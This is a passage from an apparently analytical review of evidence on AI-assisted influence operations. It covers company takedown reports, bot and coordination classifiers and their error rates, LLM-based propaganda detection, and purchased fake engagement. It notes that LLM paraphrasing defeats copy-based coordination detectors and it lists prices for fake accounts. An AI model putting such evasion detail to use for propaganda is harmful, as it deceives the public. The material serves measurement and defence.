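The two campaigns drew almost no reaction, and CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for them. It also noted that OpenAI, which is raising money to build data centres, is "not a neutral party". OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to data centres, and its evidence would not support that claim, because the operators were imitating an argument Americans were already having. Even so, a company that publishes a report on foreign accounts criticising its own industry gives its supporters an easy way to dismiss domestic critics. The report's references to "democratic AI" and "totalitarianism with AI characteristics" make this worse. The findings on the accounts look sound, but their importance alone does not easily explain why OpenAI gave them a separate report.

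### Borrowed scholars and invented reporters

The other two reports of 2026 concerned operators who built institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. An Australian professor of food chemistry appeared as the author of a paper on migration. One article on German politics referred to "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages instead of the German *Ampel*.

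The operators used ChatGPT only for promotion, such as social media posts and channel logos. Their posts had few views, though their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI graded the campaign at the low end of Category 3. Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed Le Monde's coverage of the findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

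The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 had more success. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The number of articles rose after the war between the two countries began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The outlets included the community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication, according to Bot Mutiny, so not every placement meant that an editor had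 been fooled. The operation's social media comments went largely unnoticed. OpenAI graded the articles as Category 4 and the comments as Category 2.

A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one competent writer could manage. Here AI contributed fluent English. OpenAI concluded that this operation and a Russian one in the same report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

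The Russian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls "Dark Clark", was the first the company placed in Category 5. It worked through the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Operators circulated fake recordings, including one in which a Bolivian water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government issued a denial. The operators also claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a forged official email telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. The story reached the Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to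 it. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### The 2023 forecast against the record

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, analysts at the research company Graphika, reviewed the operations known by November 2025 and concluded in *Cheap Tricks* (2025) that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low and few real users engaged. For example, CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, uses language models to plagiarise and rewrite news articles, and its operators sometimes left their prompts in the published text. Spamouflage's AI-generated news presenters moved their lips out of time with their words. Operation Overload made a fake film about the Olympics with an imitation of Tom Cruise.

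Goldstein and colleagues' 2023 forecast matches this record best on cost and volume. They were also right to expect a market for hired propaganda. Graphika found accounts on X posting AI-written comments that took pro-China, anti-China and pro-Russian positions and favoured India's ruling party, which suggests a contractor with several clients. The better and less detectable writing they expected had not appeared by late 2025.

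They had also expected AI to make operations harder to discover, but so far the widespread use of commercial chatbots has partly had the opposite effect, because an operator who asks ChatGPT for help gives an American company a record of the work. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with social media posts that the operators had generated, and without those posts it might not have found the rest.

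Selection bias weakens Graphika's conclusion about quality. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe their cases as a representative sample of documented operations, but careless operators are much more likely to be documented. Investigators can easily find a website with a stray prompt in its headline and may miss one that reads like a good local newspaper. The review therefore shows that many operators use AI badly, but it is weak evidence that nobody uses it well.

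Low engagement is also less uniform than the summary suggests. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels with pro-Chinese videos and artificial voices, gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. That is reasonable, since operators can buy views, but many people watch videos without commenting. They also describe CopyCop's engagement as minimal, yet cite a finding by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, that the operation had achieved very high visibility. VIGINUM's report concerns Storm-1516, the Russian campaign whose invented stories CopyCop's websites carry. Storm-1516 has other ways to spread a story, so it can circulate even if few people visit the websites. Jackson and Hendrix report that researchers at Clemson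 University have since followed the campaign's fabrications about Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches.

The cases that OpenAI graded in 2026 fit Graphika's description only in part.

| Operation | Reported | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | February | Argentine news sites, Facebook pages | 4, low end |
| No Bell | February | African news sites | 4, low end |
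| Fish Food | February | X and Telegram accounts with large followings | 3, top end |
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | June | Fake social media accounts | 1 and 2 |
| International Burke Institute | August | Its own website, social media and Telegram | 3, low end |
| Iranian invented journalists | October | About a dozen news and opinion outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark | October | Fake recordings, forged documents, a front think tank | 5 |

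Operators who flooded social media with comments failed in 2026, as they had before. Those who persuaded others to publish their work did better, and some took care with the text. In both Trolling Stone and No Bell, for instance, the em-dashes in the ChatGPT text were gone by the time it was published, presumably because readers take them as a sign of AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that campaigns which planted stories in established media reached wider audiences than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the grades cannot prove it, because the scale by definition puts any operation that reaches the mainstream media in Category 4 or above. View counts for the planted articles would be better evidence, and Johnson notes that the Iranian ones often drew few comments or reactions.

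Other AI companies have reported similar uses. Google wrote in January 2025 that Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of influence operations' use of its Gemini models, mainly for research, translation and drafting. Anthropic described a more unusual case in April 2025, in which a commercial operator ran more than 100 political personas with its model Claude. The operator used Claude to help with the text and also to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share real users' posts. No post went viral, but the operator seemed to prefer long-running conversations to sudden popularity. Of the published cases, this is the closest to the automated persuasion that Goldstein and colleagues had in mind.

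According to documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, and made public in August 2025, the company had built AI into systems that collect data, profile individual users and write messages to suit them, all on a large scale. The consultancy Pamir Consulting alleges that GoLaxy has links to the Chinese military. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy said they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that worked this way. Because companies tend to oversell their products, the documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, and perhaps of what Chinese officials wanted to buy, but not that anyone has used the technology successfully.

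In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Takedown reports cannot answer that question because the companies that publish them see posts and reactions but cannot compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not.

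### Why the reports make poor totals

The number of operations that a company reports is the product of several things:

reported operations = all operations × share using its service × share detected × share published.

OpenAI publishes only the number of operations it writes up, about 30. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all operations used ChatGPT, that OpenAI caught half of those and that it wrote up half of what it caught. There would then have been 240 operations in total. If OpenAI's investigators used AI agents to double their detection rate, the published number would double too, even if operators had changed nothing. Adding up several companies' reports would not give the true total either, because Doppelgänger and Spamouflage would each be counted several times.

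Companies also release figures that can be mistaken for measurements of political abuse. In the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of politicians, and Meta's image generator rejected 590,000. Many of these requests may have been for joke pictures. Anthropic reported that less than 0.5 percent of the use of its models that year was election-related, but that category is much wider than manipulation. Meta concluded that the feared risks from AI "did not materialize in a significant way", but it was judging its own platforms and had an interest in the answer.

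Each company sees only part of an operation, so even full disclosure would leave gaps. OpenAI knew that the people behind a Russian network called "Stop News" had tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools, but OpenAI (2025) could not establish which ones they finally used. Models that anyone can download leave a larger gap in what companies can see. The Chinese official's reports mentioned experiments with two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on the police's own computers. No AI company has a log of that work, and OpenAI learned of it only because the official wanted help wording a monthly report.

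## Measuring manipulation in platform data with machine learning

Takedown reports start with an operation that somebody has already noticed. To estimate the prevalence of manipulation, meaning the share of posts or accounts that are manipulative, researchers can instead collect all the posts or accounts in a defined population, such as everyone who tweeted about an election, and use software to classify each one. If researchers could repeat this measurement in the same way every year, it would track growth much better than a list of known campaigns. In practice, the software tests for something narrower than manipulation: whether an account is automated, whether several accounts behave suspiciously alike, or whether a text reads like propaganda.

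### Bot classifiers

The best-known bot classifier is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. They trained it on accounts that people had labelled "bot" or "human". For each account, the software computes more than 1,000 features, including the account's age, how often it tweets, how many followers its contacts have, the shape of its retweet network, and the grammar and sentiment of its posts. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learns which combinations of features separate the two groups. It gives each new account a score between 0 and 1. Researchers who use Botometer choose a threshold, usually 0.5, and count every account above it as a bot.

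Counting the accounts that a classifier flags can give a badly wrong estimate of how common bots are, even when the classifier is good. Suppose that 2 percent of accounts are bots, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of bots (its sensitivity) and 95 percent of humans (its specificity). Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 180 of the 200 bots and 490 of the 9,800 humans. That makes 670 flagged accounts, or 6.7 percent of the total, of which about 27 percent are bots. Although the classifier is right about 95 percent of the time, a researcher who reported 6.7 percent as the prevalence of bots would overstate it more than threefold.

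A standard correction recovers the true figure:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 94 percent, the same flagged share would give an estimated prevalence of 0.8 percent. At an assumed specificity of 93 percent, the estimate would be negative.

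*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) raises the more basic objection that counting bots with a classifier is circular. To decide doubtful cases, a classifier needs an assumption about how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Botometer's ordinary score assumes that about half of accounts are bots, and an alternative score assumes 15 percent. By moving the threshold, a researcher can get almost any answer. This is a strong argument against reporting the raw share of flagged accounts, but a weaker one against classifiers in general. Correcting for a classifier's error rates gives the right prevalence at any useful threshold, but those rates must be measured in the population under study, and studies rarely did that.

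Error rates measured elsewhere are a poor substitute because they vary widely. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classified 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 it misclassified only 0.4 percent of them, possibly because its developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That month it still flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and it missed 61 percent of the openly automated accounts listed by the site Botwiki. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tracked Botometer's scores for 4,134 verified bots and humans over three months and found the scores imprecise, especially for accounts in German.

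Other tests gave much better results. The survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports that an independent evaluation of Botometer's second version found an average accuracy above 90 percent on most collections of known bots, though the tool did worse on types of bot it had not been trained on. The two sets of findings are compatible. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes inflated results on bot benchmarks to random sampling. When researchers split one collection at random, accounts from the same bot network can end up in both the training and test data, so the classifier is tested on accounts similar to those it has already seen. A fairer test would use accounts from a later period or another platform.

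The most telling evidence comes from manual checks of accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots. A study of the 2017 German election had reported that bots made up 9.9 percent of the political parties' Twitter followers. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8 percent. They then examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a score close to the maximum. They also obtained the data from a study of tweets about vaccines, in which Botometer had flagged 198,000 of 5.1 million accounts. Of 121 flagged accounts they could inspect, 116 belonged to humans, many of them doctors and scientists, and showed no automation. The other five were harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

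These checks discredit the published counts, but they don't prove that there were no malicious bots. In the vaccine sample, 11 of the original 132 accounts had disappeared before anyone could inspect them. Twitter deleted accounts that it judged fake, so the missing ones were the most likely to be bots. Each account in the sample stood for 1,500, so the missing ones represent about 16,500. Manual inspection is also fallible. In an experiment cited by Pote (2024), in *Computational Propaganda Theory and Bot Detection System*, 656 people identified bots among 20 profiles with 71 percent accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil were more careful than that, but a well-made bot is designed to pass inspection. Their remark that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot is also hard to reconcile with the Internet Research Agency's bot network, which the US special counsel described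 in 2019. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Botometer could not measure how many malicious bots there were.

### Coordination between accounts

A bot classifier judges each account separately, so it will miss a troll farm whose staff type every post themselves. Since 2018, when Facebook introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour, more researchers have looked for groups of accounts that act alike. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026) reviewed 125 papers on the subject in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and found that most methods follow the same sequence of steps.

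The researcher first selects accounts, often the most active ones, and represents each as a list of numbers with one entry for every link, hashtag or retweeted post in the data. The simplest entry is 1 if the account shared the item and 0 if it didn't. Many studies use a weighting called TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times an account shared an item by a measure of the item's rarity, such as log(*N*/*n*) when *n* of *N* accounts shared it. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 10 then counts about ten times as much as a link shared by 5,000. This weighting is sensible because two strangers may share the day's biggest news story but are unlikely to share the same five obscure articles.

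The next step is to compare each pair of accounts, usually by the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²).

The cosine similarity between two accounts is 0 if they have no shared items in common and 1 if they share the same items in the same proportions. If each account shared three links, two of which were also shared by the other, and all links have equal weight, the cosine is 2/(√3 × √3), or 0.67. Some studies count only actions that fall within the same short window, from one second to a week, on the theory that orchestrated accounts act almost simultaneously.

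Each account then becomes a point in a network, with lines joining similar pairs. The researcher deletes the weak lines and finds clusters in what remains, either by running a program that detects densely connected groups or by treating each disconnected piece as a cluster. Analysts then read the clusters' posts to work out what the accounts were doing.

Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers usually choose the threshold for deleting lines arbitrarily, and that a value suited to one dataset will not suit another. The number of coordinated accounts a study finds therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice, as with bot scores. Honest people also commonly coordinate. Fans, protesters and party volunteers share the same posts at the same time, and cosine similarity does not distinguish them from hired accounts. To judge whether a cluster is inauthentic, many studies compute its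 members' bot scores, which reintroduces Botometer's problems.

### The software behind the accounts

Posts sometimes carry better evidence of who is behind them. Many operators control accounts through a platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software post, like and follow. Each tweet included the name of the app that sent it until X withdrew this information. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) uses these names to study 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. It excludes general-purpose and rarely used apps, leaving 496 apps and 21 million tweets.

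One group of operators disguised their tools. Saudi accounts posted through an app called "Twitter for I phone 0", and another app imitated the name of the program Tweetbot by replacing a Latin O with an identical-looking Greek letter. In the Russian data, five apps shared 12 accounts, which retweeted real newspapers alongside fake local ones such as "TodayPittsburgh". Activity on four of these apps rose and fell at the same hours, which strongly suggests that one operator ran them. The team also tested a game from a family whose apps appeared in the archives. After they authorised it on a new account, it used the account to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying them. An account that behaves like part of a network may therefore belong to someone who only authorised an app to play a game.

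Their largest cluster is less convincing. It consists of 48 apps, used in 12 campaigns, whose names are "erased" followed by a number. Pote and colleagues suspect that a commercial service rented them to different clients, but "erased" might instead be a placeholder Twitter substituted for the names of deleted apps, in which case the shared prefix would not be evidence of common ownership. The use of one app in 11 campaigns is better evidence of a shared supplier, though a popular posting tool would also appear in many campaigns.

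The team also tested how well such signals separate known operations from ordinary accounts that posted about similar subjects. For 26 campaigns, they built networks from shared hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and timing. They kept only connections stronger than expected by chance, based on 1,000 random reshufflings of the data, and scored each account by the largest number of networks that connected it to any one other account. They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen operation account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median AUC was 0.56, and adding the app names raised it to 0.64. The improvement was consistent, but even 0.64 is low for campaigns that Twitter had already identified. X has since removed the app names, so researchers cannot use this signal on new campaigns.

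### A campaign of real people

Automated methods may also look for the wrong thing. *It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026) examines how supporters of Iran's government responded on Twitter to the protests after Mahsa Amini's death in custody in September 2022. The researchers collected 78,088 Persian tweets that had each received more than 1,000 likes in a day. Five coders read the tweets, the replies and the users' profiles, and identified 1,388 supporters of the government. They judged that 84 percent of these users were probably not part of an inauthentic coordinated campaign and that only 4 percent were fake accounts. The most common tactic was abuse, which appeared in about 40 percent of the supporters' tweets, while false information appeared in about 8 percent.

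The sample favours this result. It excluded fake accounts whose posts nobody liked and those that only liked other people's posts. Bots could also have supplied some of the likes that made real supporters' tweets popular enough to be included. The study is therefore good evidence about who wrote the popular pro-government tweets, but it gives little idea of how many fake accounts were active.

Many supporters posted the same themes in their own words, such as requests to recite a blessing on the Prophet or praise for the Supreme Leader. Kermani and colleagues call this "idea astroturfing" and suspect that organisers assigned the content and left the wording to individuals. People with the same beliefs might also write similar things without instructions. Either way, software that looks for copied text would find little.

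### Classifying the text

A third approach classifies the text that an account posts rather than the account itself. In 2019 researchers released two influential collections of news articles for training such software. One labelled whole articles as propaganda according to the outlet that published them. This takes little work, but a program trained on these labels learns to recognise outlets rather than propaganda. Da San Martino's team built the other by having annotators mark the exact passages that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. A program trained on these passages can point to the sentence it classifies as manipulative. Programs trained on news articles do not transfer well to short social media posts.

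For social media, researchers mostly relied on weak labels, which a rule assigns without anyone reading the post. One rule treats a post as propaganda if someone accuses it of being propaganda in a reply. Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023), in *HQP*, compared weak labels with human ones. They gathered tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine, some of which had drawn such accusations, and favoured tweets containing typical propaganda phrases to get enough examples. Two paid workers read each of the 30,000 selected tweets, a third settled disagreements, and 4,610 were labelled as propaganda. The human labels matched the weak ones only 41 percent of the time. A language model trained on the human labels reached an AUC of 0.92. The best model reached 0.57 when trained on the same tweets with weak labels, and 0.64 when trained on an earlier weakly labelled collection. As few as 512 human-labelled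 tweets were enough to reach 0.80.

The result is a strong case for paying people to read the training data, but the classifier still isn't a usable measure of how common propaganda is. In a collection where 15 percent of tweets were propaganda, the best model found 71 percent of them, and 69 percent of the tweets it flagged were propaganda. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the other tweets. Maarouf and colleagues put the true share of propaganda on social media at well below 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, with the same error rates, only about one flagged tweet in 80 would be propaganda. The real ratio might be better, because the other tweets in the collection were also about the war and so were harder to tell apart from propaganda than tweets about football, for example.

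What the model learned is also debatable. The workers were instructed to count pro-Russian slogans as propaganda. One published example labelled as not propaganda is a tweet in capitals demanding Russia's expulsion from the UN Security Council, though it is surely meant to influence opinion. The classifier thus measures how much a tweet resembles Russian propaganda. A sincere supporter of the invasion and a paid operator could post the same sentence and get the same label.

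### Asking a language model

Researchers can now replace much of this training with a prompt. They write a definition of propaganda, perhaps with a few examples, and ask an LLM to apply it to each post. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) used this method on 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, collected around the German federal election of February 2025. The prompt described the themes of known campaigns such as Doppelgänger and told the model not to flag ordinary criticism of the government. A second model turned each flagged post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then looked for dense groups of posts, and a larger LLM summarized each group in a sentence.

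The result was 41 clusters, the largest of which had 15,379 posts accusing the government of deliberately endangering German children by letting in violent migrants. The number of clusters depends on the minimum cluster size, which the researchers set at 400 posts because that left fewer posts unassigned and kept the clusters reasonably distinct. With a minimum of 100 posts they found 118 clusters, and with a minimum of 1,000 they found 24.

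To check the filter, one person read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts without knowing which were which, and judged 66 of the flagged posts and six of the unflagged ones to be manipulative. This gives a precision (the share of flagged posts that are manipulative) of 0.66 and a recall (the share of manipulative posts that the filter flags) of 66/72, or 0.92. The precision is a fair estimate for the whole dataset, although excluding borderline posts probably raised it. The recall can't be applied to the whole dataset because the audit contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts. If the filter flagged a tenth of all posts, a share that Schneider and colleagues mention in explaining their design, correctly flagged posts would make up 6.6 percent of the total and missed ones 5.4 percent (6 percent of the remaining nine tenths). The recall would then be 6.6/12, or 0.55.

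Schneider and colleagues expect the clustering step to remove most false alarms because a stray opinion will not belong to a dense group, but popular opinions form dense groups too. In one of their examples, the filter flagged a post from someone who would vote for a party only if it promised "remigration", a far-right slogan for mass deportation, and the human reader judged the post to be a private political view. Thousands of voters held that view, and their posts would also cluster. Several of the 41 narratives were ordinary if harsh campaign talk, such as the claim that the Green politician Robert Habeck was a hypocrite who was wrecking the economy. The pipeline uses no information about who ran the accounts, so it can map the themes of an election but cannot measure how much of the material came from an influence operation.

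Moltbook avoids part of this difficulty because its users are supposed to be machines. It is a site like Reddit where AI agents, registered and prompted by people, write the posts. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify 673,127 posts, defining propaganda as rhetoric that deliberately tries to shape a collective attitude. The model labelled 1 percent of all posts, and 42 percent of political posts, as political propaganda. Ten of the site's 93,714 agents wrote 24 percent of the political propaganda. Most comments on these posts were neither political nor propagandistic.

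Two experts checked 800 of the posts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.66 on propaganda and 0.74 on politics. The model therefore agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The 1 percent figure is still uncertain, because false alarms alone could produce it if the model wrongly flagged one post in a hundred. The 42 percent figure is more reliable, because errors matter less when the thing being counted is common. Neither figure measures deception, since an agent that argues openly for a cause on a site for agents is not pretending to be a citizen.

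### Why AI-written text is harder to catch

Many coordination detectors look for accounts that post the same words. If two accounts paste the same ten messages and each message counts as one item, their cosine similarity is 1. If an operator asks an LLM to reword every message for the second account, the similarity falls to 0, although the campaign and its argument are unchanged. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, points out that paraphrase and translation now remove this overlap at no cost. Iranian organisers may also have avoided the overlap in 2022 by letting supporters choose their own words, but they needed willing supporters.

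The obvious remedy is to use embeddings to compare meanings instead of words. Jose and colleagues did this on Moltbook, counting two posts as the same narrative if the cosine of their embeddings was at least 0.80, a level at which their human judges agreed on every pair. By this measure, about a fifth of the agents that posted repeatedly in a single community reused narratives heavily. The method can find a reworded message, but it will also match posts by two real people who hold the same opinion. One purpose of *TeleTwin* is to measure how much coordination the method can recover.

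Classifiers that use a single account's writing to detect bots have a similar weakness. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.84. Realistic rewriting of the bots' posts lowered the AUC by 0.06, and replacing the text features with values drawn from human accounts lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers treat these two drops as the lower and upper limits of the damage an LLM could do. A classifier that used the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.98 throughout, but it was bound to, because the second test altered only the text features. Operators can also automate behaviour. The commercial operator that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used Claude to decide when each persona should like or share a post.

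Detectors trained to recognise AI-written text go out of date. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) compared text from two open models and found the larger one's output harder to detect, so a detector needs new training data whenever operators switch to a better model. Signals that do not depend on wording should last longer, because accounts that promote a website must still link to it and accounts hired to amplify a politician must still share that politician's posts. These signals work best against amplification and worst against personas that write original comments without links.

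### What the methods can show about change

A study of a single period can describe which themes were common or how concentrated the activity was, but it cannot show a trend. The German, Moltbook and Persian studies each cover a single period, and Mannocci and colleagues found few papers that examine change over time in any depth. Repeated studies are hard to compare because the flagged share depends on the classifier's errors as well as on the prevalence. In the earlier example, a rise in prevalence from 2 to 4 percent would raise the flagged share from 6.7 to 8.4 percent. A fall in specificity from 95 to about 93.3 percent would have the same effect with no new bots. Botometer's errors changed by far more than that between 2018 and 2019, when its false alarm rate among members of Congress dropped from 47 percent to almost zero.

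Using the same software in both periods helps. Researchers can store a copy of an open model, such as those in the German study, and run it again years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model it hosts. But an unchanged detector can become less accurate because the accounts change. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), recent studies found coordinated accounts adjusting the intervals between their posts and imitating the language of genuine communities. The subjects of propaganda change too, so a classifier trained on posts about the war in Ukraine may not recognise propaganda about something else.

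To measure a trend credibly, researchers would therefore need people to label a fresh random sample from each period, so that they could re-estimate the error rates and correct for them. These samples have to be large when manipulation is rare. Researchers would also have to collect posts as they appear, because old posts downloaded today include only what the platform has left up, which makes past years look less manipulated than they were. X has made this work much harder by raising the price of access to its data.

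Without such checks, the spread of LLMs could make manipulation seem to decline. If a detector found fewer copied messages each year after 2022, researchers could not tell from that alone whether operators had stopped posting them or had started rewording them with a chatbot.

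## Test purchases and audits of platforms and chatbots

Detection software has uncertain error rates because researchers rarely know for sure which accounts are fake. Audits avoid this problem because the researchers create the manipulation themselves, or give a system a known falsehood, and record how the system responds. A team that buys a hundred fake likes knows that all hundred are fake and can check how many remain a month later. But an audit covers only the cases its designers chose, and much of the disagreement about chatbots arises from that choice.

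### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has bought fake engagement in six rounds since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered four fake accounts on each of seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. It then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers and watched what the platforms removed.

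The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, using 30,011 accounts. The total cost was €252, or possibly twice that, because the report gives this sum once for these purchases and once for a separate test of advertisements. On X, €10 would buy 156,000 views. A ready-made fake account cost about one cent on Instagram or X and about 70 cents on the Russian network VKontakte.

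| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2022 | Same, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 82.3% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 55% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| Facebook | 39% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| TikTok | 4% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
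| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The report gives both figures for TikTok, and one is presumably a misprint. Even the higher one is an improvement on 2024. The seven platforms removed an average of 50.4 percent of the fake accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. Without VKontakte, the average is 43 percent. Deleting an account does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced, however. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and all the fake engagement on Bluesky remained.

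Whether manipulation has become cheaper depends on how long the buyer needs it to last. The team tracks the price of a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. In 2025 the basket cost more than a year earlier on X, YouTube and Instagram, and less on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. For a buyer who wants engagement that survives the month, the price that matters is

price per lasting unit = price per unit delivered / share still online.

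By this measure, lasting engagement became more expensive on X, YouTube and Instagram, because the basket price rose and the surviving share fell. For it to become cheaper on the other two platforms, the basket price would have had to fall by more than 15 percent on Facebook and more than 29 percent on VKontakte.

A buyer who wants a post to look popular on the eve of an election cares more about fast delivery than about how much fake engagement remains a month later. Delivery also slowed, from about 96 percent of orders within 72 hours in 2024 to 76.5 percent in 2025, and fake accounts became more expensive on every platform. Manipulation therefore seems to have become somewhat harder to buy in the latest round, after a period up to 2022 in which most platforms made little or no progress. The comparison is rough, because the team used more sellers in 2025 and any one round is a small sample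 of a large market.

The team could still easily automate the creation of accounts on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, though Facebook and Bluesky suspended its automated accounts at once. When it reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok, the only company that agreed to discuss the findings, removed the fake activity from the posts it was shown but left it on the others. This suggests the company could recognise the activity when shown it but was not routinely finding it.

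The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, set one up themselves on X, and spent €130 on campaigns that drew 206,234 views. They then ordered fake comments on the advertisements. Instagram let through more than three times the number ordered, X about a quarter and YouTube about a fifth, while Facebook and TikTok blocked almost all of them. Advertisements are more concerning than fake likes in one respect, because the platform itself shows them to real people.

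The experiment gives some idea of who else hires these sellers. Most of what the fake accounts promoted was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams, but some accounts also boosted attacks on the Biden administration on X, followed critics of Donald Trump on Bluesky, and followed Indian politicians on Facebook. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues noticed more posts praising China's military than in earlier rounds, but they acknowledge that this is weak evidence that anyone in China paid for them. Fake accounts may also follow popular pages just to look normal.

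Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the payments but could follow only four of ten, because payment services had mixed the rest with other customers' money. An address used by one seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. The payments averaged roughly $390, which suggests that customers buy in bulk. The seller's income fell after the election year of 2024. These sums are minimums because they cover only known addresses.

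The experiment tests the platforms' defences. Because the posts were harmless and the accounts that liked them were fake, it does not measure influence on people or how many voters see manipulated posts.

### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

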